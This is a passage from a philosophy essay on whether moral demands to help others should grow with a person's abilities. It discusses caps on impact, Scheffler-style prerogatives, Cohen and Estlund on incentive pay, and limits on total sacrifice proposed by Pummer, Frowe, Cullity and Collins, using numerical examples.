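Greater capability can restore a permission as well as remove one, because some projects become worthwhile only at a certain level of ability. Suppose an engineer designs water systems by day and tries to prove a theorem in the evenings, and her mathematical skill helps with both. Each evening she spends on the theorem deprives communities without clean water of 2k units. At first an evening is worth 1 unit to her, because she is only playing with the problem. When k reaches 8, she sees how to finish the proof, and each evening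 is now worth 10 units. If M is 10, she may work on the theorem while k is 5 or less, but not when k is between 5 and 8. She may work on it again from 8 to 50, because her weighted stake is now 100, but above 50 she must give it up.

Whether such gains grow in proportion depends partly on what makes a project good for its owner. If its value to her depends on how much she cares about it, greater ability doesn't change the gain in any regular way, as with the two sisters and their dictionary. A defender who relies on Scheffler's rationale, which appeals to how much people care, can't also assume that a project matters more to its owner whenever it becomes more valuable to the world.

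On another view, achievement is good for a person in itself, and greater achievements are better for her. The engineer would then lose more by abandoning an important theorem than a minor puzzle, even if she enjoyed them equally. This gives some support to the argument about ratios, but an opera could contribute more to its composer's life than a song without contributing fifty times as much. Any pleasure the opera gives audiences already reduces L, as in the violinist's case.

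Money can also matter because someone needs it for a project. Bohmann and colleagues found that their participants' sense of purpose in life rose by 0.25 standard deviations and that they felt more in control of their lives. An average across thousands of people would not show the few who could have a workshop only with an extra $50,000. The logarithmic curve poorly estimates what such a person would lose without the money. Once she has the workshop, though, a second $50,000 may do little for her, while it could do as much for others as the first. Her gains would grow in proportion to her power only if she kept finding larger projects that needed all of it.

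### Whether larger gains make up for a cap

A supporter of caps might grant all this and reply that the surgeon's life has improved enough to make up for what she loses. Suppose that when k is 1, the evening is worth 1 unit to her and the rest of her day is worth 10, for a total of 11. When k is 10, better pay and more interesting cases have raised the rest of her day to 13. If she spends her evenings quietly at home, she loses 1 unit to the cap and is left with 13, which is more than the 11 of a colleague who never improved. The cap does not penalize her by the standard of equal well-being, though it still does by the standard of equal sacrifice.

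The result changes if her gains come from the evenings. Suppose the rest of the day is still worth 10, and her private operations have made the evening worth 10 as well. She would have 20 without the cap, but losing the evening leaves her with 10, which is less than her colleague's 11. A cap therefore can't be defended by pointing to gains that it also takes away.

A cap also applies to people whose greater abilities have not made them better off. A district nurse may learn to organise vaccination campaigns while on the same salary and in the same small flat. Because she can now prevent far more illness, a cap no longer permits her to take an evening off, though nothing in her life has improved to compensate. If the aim is to claim something back from people who have benefited from their abilities, it would make more sense to consider how well off they are than how many people they could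 help.

The argument about compensation is better at answering a complaint than at establishing a duty. If the surgeon complains that being more able gives her a worse life than her colleague, it may be enough to point to her salary and interesting work. But her good fortune doesn't imply that she must give up any particular evening. A duty to do so has to come from how much her patients need her, which was the original question.

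### Cohen on incentive pay

The same issue arises when talented people ask for high salaries. Rawls's difference principle allows income inequality if it makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. A talented person's high salary could pass this test if the person would otherwise choose less productive work and taxes on the extra output help the poor. G. A. Cohen replied that such people make the high salary necessary by refusing to work as productively without it.

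Johannsen, in *Cohen on Rawls*, distinguishes two senses in which an inequality can be necessary. If trainees in a very stressful job could not finish the training without expensive holidays, the inequality is necessary whatever anyone intends. But most incentives are necessary only because talented people would choose not to do the work for less. Cohen thought that people who sincerely accept the difference principle, and who believe that unnecessary inequalities are unjust, would not choose to make them necessary. If they did the same work for ordinary pay, the money saved could go to the worst off.

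Estlund (1998) points out in *Liberalism, Equality, and Fraternity in Cohen's Critique of Rawls* that Cohen accepted that everyone may pursue self-interest to some reasonable extent, even when this leaves badly off people worse off than they need be. A review of Cohen's *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that he approved of higher pay for especially arduous or stressful work, because the extra money balances the extra burden and so makes people more equal overall. But Cohen thought this prerogative to pursue self-interest was unlikely to justify "the existing contrast of luxury and want".

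Macleod (2005), in *Economic Incentives and Liberal Equality*, partly supports him. Macleod thinks that liberal egalitarians can generally justify inequalities that result from incentive payments that compensate people for something, but that other incentive payments are more problematic. Seana Shiffrin has defended a conclusion close to Cohen's, arguing that people who regard the distribution of talent as morally arbitrary should not use their own talents to bargain for more.

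### Estlund's reply

Estlund argues that if Cohen allows for self-interest, he must also allow for other motives that can produce just as much inequality. A person may act out of affection for particular people, for their own sake. She may have a stronger duty to someone else, as when she has carelessly driven over a rich neighbour's garden and has to repair it instead of producing free educational software. She may also pursue other morally important aims, even if they don't outweigh the needs of the poor. Estlund thinks it would be odd to let people favour themselves but not a brother.

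In Estlund's main example, Paul earns about $30,000 a year running a restaurant, which he enjoys, while his brother Peter keeps house for them both and finds it burdensome. Paul has always wanted to be a doctor in a poor area, and Peter wants to be a musician. Paul would happily work as a doctor for about $30,000 if he had only himself to consider, but he won't do it for less than $100,000, because on less Peter could not pursue music while continuing to manage the household. Estlund thinks it would be unfair for Paul, who is already happier in his work, to pursue an even better life and leave Peter behind. Cohen must either permit Paul to hold out for the money or tell Peter to settle for housework so that Paul can serve the poor.

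Scheffler's formula does not protect Paul as it stands. He would lose nothing by becoming a doctor at his present income, so it requires him to accept the post if patients would lose anything by his refusal. It would protect him only if it let him give extra weight to Peter's good as well as his own. The gains on his side of the comparison could then grow much further with his capability. One person can use only so many comforts, but a man with a large enough income could pay for the projects of all his friends and cousins. Estlund, however, denies that people may advance the interests of those they love without restraint.

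Estlund's other examples are less dramatic. Mary wants higher pay so that she can send her children to college, and Carl wants it so that his mother can have paid care at home instead of living in a lonely group home. Larry needs it for an expensive artistic hobby. Sara would like to visit a distant friend as often as he visits her. Estlund asks which of them gives too little weight to equality. Larry's claim seems the weakest, but it fits an ordinary prerogative best, because only he wants the money just for a project of his own.

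Estlund grants that an ethos of fraternity would condemn pure selfishness in the market, and he doesn't claim to know how much inequality the permitted motives would produce. He says only that it could be a lot, though no more than pure selfishness would produce under the difference principle. Even this modest conclusion is a problem for Cohen, who needs the permitted inequality to be small. Estlund also thinks that the difference principle alone may tolerate too much inequality, and that Rawls's requirement of roughly equal political influence might set stricter limits. Someone whose prerogative lets her become rich enough to buy a television station gains power over other citizens, which we would overlook if we compared only how comfortably they live.

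Cohen could answer by appealing to his later view that justice is one value among several. As Johannsen explains it, a principle of justice gives people a reason to act but does not settle what they should do once other values count too. Cohen could then say that Paul may take the $100,000 and that the resulting inequality is still unjust. Estlund wanted to show that permitted motives do not make the result unjust, so he and Cohen would still disagree about justice, but their disagreement would not affect whether Paul may take the money. Estlund discusses only permissions to depart from the demands of social justice, and leaves open whether people have similar permissions to depart from the demands of morality in general.

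### How much a constant weight lets talented people keep

The logarithmic curve gives a rough idea of what a fixed weight permits. Suppose well-being rises with the logarithm of income, the poorest people an earner can help live on $15,000 a year, and she can give them money without waste. An extra dollar is then worth a tenth as much to someone on $150,000 as to someone on $15,000. With M at 10, she may therefore keep her income up to $150,000 and must give away anything above that.

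| | Most she can earn | What she may keep at a weight of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Nurse | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Surgeon | $400,000 | $150,000 |
| Banker | $2,000,000 | $150,000 |

All four may give their own good the same weight, but the surgeon ends up with six times as much as the cleaner. So the weight can stay constant while more capable people keep more for themselves, and in this respect Estlund is right that a prerogative can justify a good deal of inequality. Yet the banker, who can earn five times as much as the surgeon, keeps no more than the surgeon does. Cohen could therefore also be right that no reasonable prerogative would justify the contrast between great luxury and great want.

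The limit depends heavily on the size of M and on whom the earner can help. At a weight of 2, it would be $30,000, and the nurse would have to give away half her salary. If all four can send money to people living on $1,000 a year, a weight of 10 sets the limit at $10,000, and even the cleaner must give away most of what she earns. Estlund admits that it is hard to say how permissive the prerogatives are. The curve is least certain at the highest incomes, and it ignores projects that need a lot of money at once. If happiness stops rising at $200,000, nobody can cite her own everyday happiness as a reason to keep more than that, whatever weight she may give it.

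### Choosing an occupation

Keeping a high salary is different from refusing to do a job without one. Suppose a woman could be a surgeon or a landscape gardener. At equal pay, gardening is better for her by 5 units a week, but patients lose 2k units a week if she does not operate. With M at 10, she may choose gardening as long as 2k is no more than 50. When k is 10, patients lose 20 units, so she may turn down surgery at ordinary pay, and a hospital that wants her must offer a salary large enough to make up her 5 units. A prerogative supports this incentive payment, which is also compensation in Macleod's sense.

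When k is 30, her patients would lose 60, so she must become a surgeon even at ordinary pay. She may not hold out for more, even though a hospital would now pay her much more than before. If she prefers surgery anyway, she was never permitted to hold out, because operating at ordinary pay is no sacrifice. In this example, a constant weight supports incentive pay for people of moderate talent but not for the most talented, which is closer to Cohen's view than to how labour markets work.

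The gardener's freedom to choose would be more secure if it came from a right instead of a weight. Douglas MacKay has argued that citizens in a Rawlsian society can justify a wide range of incentive payments to one another, because they have a right to choose their occupations based on many different values. On this account, the gardener has that right whether k is 10 or 30, and she does not have to show that her preference is worth more than a tenth of what patients would lose. She may choose gardening because she cares more about plants than operating theatres, and society can offer her more money if it wants her to change her mind.

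This is a kind of constant latitude, at least over the choice of a career. But like the rights Nozick defended, it is a matter of justice, and she might still treat her patients badly by continuing to garden. MacKay's argument is also weaker for someone who wants to be a surgeon and asks for more money only because the hospital will pay it, since she has already chosen her occupation and is only negotiating her pay.

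Cohen's supporters can reply that freedom of occupation does not require high pay. If citizens cared enough about equality, the gardener could choose to become a surgeon for an ordinary salary, and society would have equality, free choice of occupation and the benefit of her skill. Rawls gave up some equality to keep the other two. *Solving which trilemma* presents the debate as a choice between these solutions and traces much of it to different definitions of the three aims. For example, Cohen thought a duty that no law enforces leaves freedom of occupation intact, while Casal thinks it may not.

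Cohen's position also weakens the defence of caps that appeals to compensation. A surgeon who has to give up her evenings might accept that her large salary makes up for them. If she ought to do the same work for ordinary pay, she loses both her evenings and the extra pay, and her greater skill may bring her nothing extra except the satisfaction of using it.

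## Limiting total sacrifice instead of impact

An impact cap makes what a person owes depend on how much good she can do, and a fixed weight does the same less directly. Another option is to limit how much she has to give up and let the good she does vary with her ability.

Suppose two doctors each have 1,000 free hours a year, and each owes a tenth of them to people in danger. The ordinary doctor saves one life every 20 hours, and her colleague saves one every 2 hours. Each gives up 100 hours, but the ordinary doctor saves 5 people and her colleague saves 50. The table compares this rule with two rules about results.

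| Rule | Ordinary doctor | Abler doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Give a tenth of your free time | 100 hours, 5 lives | 100 hours, 50 lives |
| Save 25 people | 500 hours, 25 lives | 50 hours, 25 lives |
| Leave no more than 25 people to die whom you could have saved | 500 hours, 25 lives | 950 hours, 475 lives |

The rules based on results leave the more capable doctor with either almost no duty or almost no free time. Requiring equal shares of time avoids both outcomes, as it did for the two chemists. If she became ten times better again, she would save 500 people without giving up any more time.

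Her choices would still narrow a little. If she would enjoy planting trees as much as treating patients, she can't cite any sacrifice as a reason to spend her hundred hours on trees. If she would enjoy planting trees slightly more, that gives her some reason to do it, but the better she is at medicine, the harder that choice is to justify.

The rule resembles the protected zone of free time that Scheffler rejected, but it limits only what a person must give up to help others. It does not permit harm, so the sadist in his example could not use it to justify hurting people. Scheffler's worry about a divided life still partly applies, since a doctor who finished her hundred hours in January could ignore other people's needs until the following year.

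### Why small demands add up

A rule that weighs each sacrifice separately sets no limit on the total. In *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*, Cullity (2009) starts from the judgment, accepted by almost everyone, that I must save someone's life if doing so requires very little sacrifice. He points out that aid agencies give well-off people this opportunity almost continually. Each rescue requires only a small sacrifice, but so many people are in desperate need that anyone who keeps applying the judgment will end up giving away nearly everything.

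Giving extra weight to one's own interests does not prevent this. As with the surgeon's 300 emergency calls, the ratio of the helper's sacrifice to the good she does is no higher for the whole series than for each act. A larger weight excuses her only from the less effective rescues. Cullity allows that I may give my own interests "much more weight" than other people's. The problem remains as long as I must still save a life when the sacrifice is trivial, and hardly anyone would defend a weight large enough to excuse me from that.

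A believer in fixed weights could accept the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is easier to accept than the consequentialist's demand because it is less extreme. But it becomes more extreme as people become more capable. Giving up an evening that once would have done too little good to be obligatory becomes obligatory when it would save a life, and so does giving up every other evening like it.

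Two cases test the alternatives. Ruth, a retired teacher, has lost 600 units of well-being by giving to charity, which is the most anyone could be morally required to lose if total sacrifice is capped at 600. She now passes a drowning child whom she could save for one dollar. Ines has also lost 600 units, by giving up 600 evenings to organise vaccinations. She is so good at it that each further evening would save ten people, and she has 2,400 evenings left in her career, enough to save 24,000. In both cases, a life is worth 1,000 units, an evening is worth 1 unit to Ines, and a dollar is worth a thousandth of a unit to Ruth.

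### A fixed ceiling

A fixed ceiling allows Ines to stop. A defender of constancy wants this result, because a less gifted organiser would also have owed 600 evenings. But the ceiling also allows Ruth to walk past the child, and nobody would accept her earlier generosity as an excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a case like hers as a serious objection to ceilings.

One fix is to exempt very small costs from the ceiling, so that a person who has reached it must still help when helping would cost her only a few dollars, say. Ruth must then save the child. But if she meets another child tomorrow and a hundred the day after, the exempt costs add up just as the original ones did.

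Ruth could also hold something back. If she plans to stop at 590 units, she has 10 left for emergencies, enough for 10,000 rescues at a dollar each. This is sensible advice, and it would cover as many drowning children as anyone is likely to meet. But it does not explain why she would have to save the child if she had failed to plan.

A lifetime ceiling also doesn't settle when the sacrifice is due, so someone who owes 600 evenings can always say she will start next year. Douglas Portmore's account of rationality faces a similar problem. He assesses sequences of acts, perhaps spanning a whole life, before single acts, so relaxing today can be rational because a person could relax today and volunteer tomorrow. Taken alone, this would let someone relax every day until there was hardly time left to volunteer. Portmore adds a duty to make other people's good an important end, which people must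 fulfil through what they actually do. A lifetime ceiling needs a similar addition, perhaps a yearly minimum.

It is also unclear how high the limit on total sacrifice should be. Liam Murphy proposes that a person must do only what her share would be if everyone else did theirs. Many well-off people could contribute to famine relief, so each would owe fairly little, and none would owe more if others gave nothing. Critics object with a case in which two people could save a third person's life for $20. If one refuses to pay his $10, the other has no duty on Murphy's view to pay the full amount, even though $20 is little to pay to save a life.

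Murphy's proposal protects people less as their abilities become rarer. If a thousand organisers could do what Ines does, her share of the work would be a thousandth, but if she is the only one, all of it may be hers, because nobody else has failed to do their part. Unlike this share of the work, the doctors' equal share of their time stays the same when one person becomes more skilled than everyone else.

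### Weights that rise with the sacrifice

A less rigid approach gives a person's own good more weight as she has more to lose. Tim Mulgan's *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* offers an improved version of Scheffler's prerogative in which losses, values and reasons do not stay in proportion. Kamm and Pummer have also suggested that larger losses may count for proportionately more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who may refuse to suffer a headache only if others would gain less than five times as much as she would lose. If she would lose her legs or her life, she may refuse unless they would gain twenty or thirty times as much. Some losses, such as being tortured to death, might be so bad that she may always refuse them.

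A fixed weight large enough to excuse someone from dying to save two strangers might also excuse her from putting up with a headache to spare a stranger several worse ones. A rising weight can allow her to refuse the large sacrifice without also allowing her to refuse the small one.

Giving small losses a lower weight does not help when a large sacrifice comes in small instalments. Suppose that 1,000 headaches are as bad for someone as losing her legs. If each headache has a weight of five, she must suffer all 1,000 as long as each spares others a little more than five times as much harm. If losing her legs has a weight of twenty, she could refuse to lose them for the same total benefit. This approach rightly requires Ruth to save the child, but it also requires Ines to give up all her remaining evenings, because each is a small loss.

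In a 2023 book, Pummer proposes applying the rising weight to a person's whole life. The more she has sacrificed or will sacrifice, the more others must stand to gain before she has to sacrifice more. How well this works depends on how steeply the weight rises. Suppose it starts at 10 and increases by 10 for every 100 units she has given up. After 600 evenings, Ines may count her own good 70 times over, but she must carry on, because each evening saves ten people and so is worth 10,000 units to others. At that rate, she could stop only after giving up nearly 100,000 evenings, which is more than anyone has in a lifetime.

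Now suppose the weight doubles with every 50 units given up. After 600 units it is about 41,000. Ines may stop, because 41,000 times her 1 unit is more than 10,000. She could have stopped after about 498 evenings. Ruth must still save the child, because 41,000 times a thousandth of a unit is only 41, and the child would lose 1,000. This version gives the right answer in both cases. The table shows how it would treat people who can do more than Ines and people who can do less.

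| Lives saved per evening | Evenings owed with a ceiling of 600 | Evenings owed if the weight doubles every 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | About 332 |
| 10 | 600 | About 498 |
| 100 | 600 | About 664 |
| 1,000 | 600 | About 830 |

More capable people owe more, but not in proportion to their ability. Each tenfold increase in ability adds about 166 evenings to what a person must give up out of the 3,000 in a career, so someone who can do a thousand times as much good gives up only two and a half times as many evenings. Many people might find this more reasonable than either a constant total or a total that grows until no evenings are left. The numbers are invented, though, and Pummer's idea doesn't determine how fast the weight should rise.

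The last row of the table shows a difficulty for any strict limit on total sacrifice. If Ines could save a thousand people in an evening, she would sacrifice a thousandth of a unit per life, the same as Ruth would to save the drowning child. Anyone who says that Ruth must pay the dollar but that Ines may stay at home must explain how one life for a dollar differs from a thousand lives for an evening. The evening is a larger sacrifice, but a thousand deaths are also much worse than one, so it is easier to believe that Ines should go in than that she may stay at home.

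The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proposes that, however much a person has already given, she should still have to save a life if doing so would only dirty her clothes. But if the weight never stops doubling, even Ruth is allowed to keep her dollar once she has lost about 830 units. One could cap the weight, but then a person whose opportunities are good enough to outweigh it would never be allowed to stop giving. If the opportunities never run out, a permanent duty to save lives at trivial sacrifice is incompatible with any limit on total sacrifice. Most people will never have endless opportunities of this kind, and those most likely to have them are very capable or very rich.

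The weight can also fall when someone has wrongly refused to help in the past. In the encyclopedia's example, a person has repeatedly refused when others would have gained far more than ten times what she would have lost. She may now have to help even when they would gain only nine times as much as she would lose, though another person would be free to refuse. The entry suggests that people who "give back" in retirement may be responding to something like this. The effect has to be limited as well, because no amount of past selfishness should oblige a person to die to save two others.

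### Frowe's limited-use view

Every proposal so far lets a person limit how much she helps because of what she herself would sacrifice. In *Help!* (due from Oxford University Press at the end of October 2026), Frowe argues that we have only a limited duty to use *ourselves* as a means of benefiting others. She rejects the idea that we may refuse to rescue people because we are permitted to care more about our own interests. She developed her view in a 2021 essay, "The Limited Use View of the Duty to Save".

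Her account is agent-neutral, so the limit does not come from a special permission for Ines to favour herself. On this view, the reason Ines may refuse to go on organising vaccinations is closely connected to the reason other people may not force her to. A prerogative needn't connect the two, since Scheffler's formula could permit her to stay at home without implying anything about whether the government may conscript her.

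The account also avoids Kagan's objection about the rich uncle, because a limit on how far we must use ourselves for others does not permit us to harm them for our own benefit.

This view gives a new reason to keep prerogatives constant as capabilities grow. When the abler doctor works for 100 hours, she devotes no more of herself to helping others than the ordinary doctor does in the same time, although her results are ten times as good. If the limit concerns only how much of herself a person must devote to helping others, it should be the same for both doctors.

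Ines's latitude is less certain to stay the same when thousands of lives are at stake. Many philosophers believe that we may harm one person to prevent a much greater harm to others, and Frowe's book discusses when we must act on that justification. If saving 24,000 people could justify others in using Ines against her will, the link between forcing and refusing suggests that she may also lose her permission to refuse. Her latitude would then shrink for much the same reason as under an impact cap, but only when the stakes are very high.

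The two test cases also depend on how the limit applies over time. If it applies to each rescue separately, Ruth must save the child and Ines must keep giving up evenings, since neither has to do much on any one occasion. If it applies to everything a person does for others over her life, Ines may stop, but perhaps Ruth may also refuse. One could distinguish the cases by saying that spending Ruth's dollar does not use *Ruth* in the way that taking up an evening uses Ines. That would require Ruth to save the child, but it would also leave very rich people with little protection for their money, so the limited-use view, like self-ownership, would give a surgeon a better excuse than an heir.

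### The goods we help others to enjoy

Cullity explains the limit on moral demands differently, arguing that the duty to help already presupposes that people may enjoy their own lives.

Cullity begins with a cold man who would benefit from a warm coat that belongs to someone else. If it would be wrong for the man to have the coat, his interest in it cannot by itself oblige anyone to give it to him. Cullity concludes that a person's interest in something can oblige others to help her get it only if it is not wrong for her to have it.

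He then observes that we sometimes have a duty to help people with things other than survival. If I could easily pass on some information that would reunite you with a dear friend, or stop you from missing your flight, it could be wrong of me not to. Goods like friendships, projects and pleasures are also much of the reason it matters to save your life, since they make continuing to live good for you. So if I have a duty to save you for the sake of your interests, it can't be wrong for you to pursue such goods. Cullity infers that it can't be wrong for me to pursue them either. An argument that starts from the duty to save a life and repeats it until I must give up all such goods therefore contradicts its own starting point.

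He therefore recommends what he calls an aggregative approach. I should consider the total sacrifice involved in responding to other people's needs, and I may refuse once it is so large that others could have a duty to help me avoid it. He claims only that nobody can derive a much more demanding morality by applying the duty to save a life over and over. He allows that another argument could support one, and he does not claim to have proved the ordinary judgments about beneficence.

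Richard Arneson replied to an earlier version of Cullity's argument, in which someone with $1,000 can either spend it on pleasures or give it to people in need, who might also spend it on pleasures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that Cullity had confused what is right with what is good. A pleasure is good for the person who has it even if she ought to have given the money away. Poor people would also get more pleasure from $1,000 than a rich person would, so giving it to them does more good even if they spend it wrongly.

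The case of the coat gives Cullity a partial answer. The coat would be good for the man because it would keep him warm, but this doesn't oblige me to give it to him. So the fact that something would be good for a person is not always enough to create a duty to provide it. Arneson could answer that the owner's claim to the coat explains why there is no duty in this case, and that no owner stands to lose anything when a poor woman spends a gift of $1,000 on a party. Cullity's principle doesn't seem to cover her as clearly as it covers the man with the coat.

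Cullity's argument from presupposition has another weakness, which matters more for capable people. It infers "it is not wrong for me to pursue these goods" from "it is not wrong for you", but Cullity allows that a morally relevant difference between two people can block this inference. Ines can save ten people in an evening, while most of the people she vaccinates can't save anyone. If that difference is relevant, it could be wrong for her to spend her evenings with friends even though it isn't wrong for them. Cullity could reply that a life without friendship or projects is as bad for Ines as for them, despite her skill. But that reply relies on how much she would sacrifice, and the argument was meant to work without considering that.

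If the step holds, it supports a nearly constant limit on total sacrifice. Ines reaches that limit when she has lost too many of the goods that make a life worth living by helping, however many people she saves in an evening. She would certainly be free to stop before giving up all 3,000. Ruth's case is harder. Cullity insists that his argument does not count against the judgment that it is wrong to refuse someone great help when it requires only a trivial sacrifice, and giving a dollar will not deprive Ruth of a friend or a project. Yet if she may refuse to add anything to a total that is already substantial, she may refuse to give the dollar.

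### Which sacrifices count

A limit on total sacrifice also requires some way of adding up what a person has given. Collins takes up a closely related question in *When Does ‘Can’ imply ‘Ought’?*, which starts with Stan Lee's line from *Spider-Man* about great power and great responsibility. Collins restates the line as the principle that you have a duty to fulfil someone's important interests if you can do so at not too high a cost, then asks which costs are relevant and distinguishes three kinds.

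One measure of sacrifice is the helper's net loss, compared with what would have happened if she had not helped. If a drowning child's parents reward his rescuer, the reward can make up for her muddy shoes. Vanessa Carbonell holds that the gross loss matters instead, because a gain in one part of life does not really compensate for a loss in another. Collins replies that some gains do compensate, but accepts that a few losses, perhaps those of close family or basic civil rights, are too bad for any accompanying benefit to make up for.

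Whether the limit counts net or gross sacrifice matters a great deal for capable people, because others often pay them well for helping. Suppose each evening Ines gives up is still a loss of 1 unit, but she gets a fee and some public admiration worth 0.8 to her. With a ceiling of 600 units, she may stop after 600 evenings if gross sacrifice counts. If only net sacrifice counts, each evening uses up 0.2 units, so she may not stop until she has given up all 3,000. Net sacrifice seems the better measure of whether her life has gone badly. But a person who has not had a free evening in her whole career may reasonably feel that she has given enough, whatever she earned.

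Collins also counts losses to the recipient. A clumsy swimmer may save a child but give him a concussion, and this bears on whether she should attempt the rescue. Collins requires that the expected gains and losses to helper and recipient add up to at least zero. Unless the helper's losses get extra weight, this would allow very heavy demands on her. The child's concussion may also be a reason for her not to attempt the rescue, but it would be odd to add it to her own lifetime total of sacrifices, since she did not suffer it.

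The last kind of cost arises when a person helps in place of someone who would have done it better. I might be wearing expensive high heels, for example, and rescue the child when you were about to do it in cheap gumboots. Collins thinks displacing your help makes my duty weaker than yours, and that the person best placed to help has the strongest duty. Skill often makes someone the best placed, so capable people would have more of these strong duties than others. A ceiling would limit how much they have to give, but competing duties would excuse them less often before they reached it.

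Like Cullity, Collins thinks we must add up sacrifices. If saving a life takes a day, saving 20,000 people takes almost 55 years, and we can't see why that is too much by looking at any single rescue. But if the total excuses a person from all the rescues together, it might seem to excuse her from each of them. In Collins's example, only Peter can save 100 drowning children, and he would become dangerously ill if he rescued more than ten. He still isn't free to save none. Collins suggests he should rank the rescues by how much is at stake for the children and for himself, then work down the list until he reaches his limit. If several are tied, he may choose among them.

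If Ruth applied this method to her whole life, she would put saving a child for a dollar near the top of her list, ahead of most of her donations to charity. Ines should likewise spend her 600 evenings where they do the most good, so her skill will affect how she spends them even if it does not affect how many she owes.

Not every sacrifice we make to behave well should count towards the limit. Cullity argues that small demands also add up when we respect other people's freedom and when we do our part in worthwhile common projects. Someone might have to stop driving because a neighbour can't tolerate exhaust fumes, stay out of crowded streets for the sake of people who hate crowds, and join every deserving campaign. Cullity thinks these demands need limits too, and it seems arbitrary to leave them out of the total when they can take over a life just as charity can. But the owner of the thousand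 polluting factories would lose 1,000 units by not dumping waste that would poison the people downstream. If that loss counted, he would pass a ceiling of 600 before he had helped anyone.
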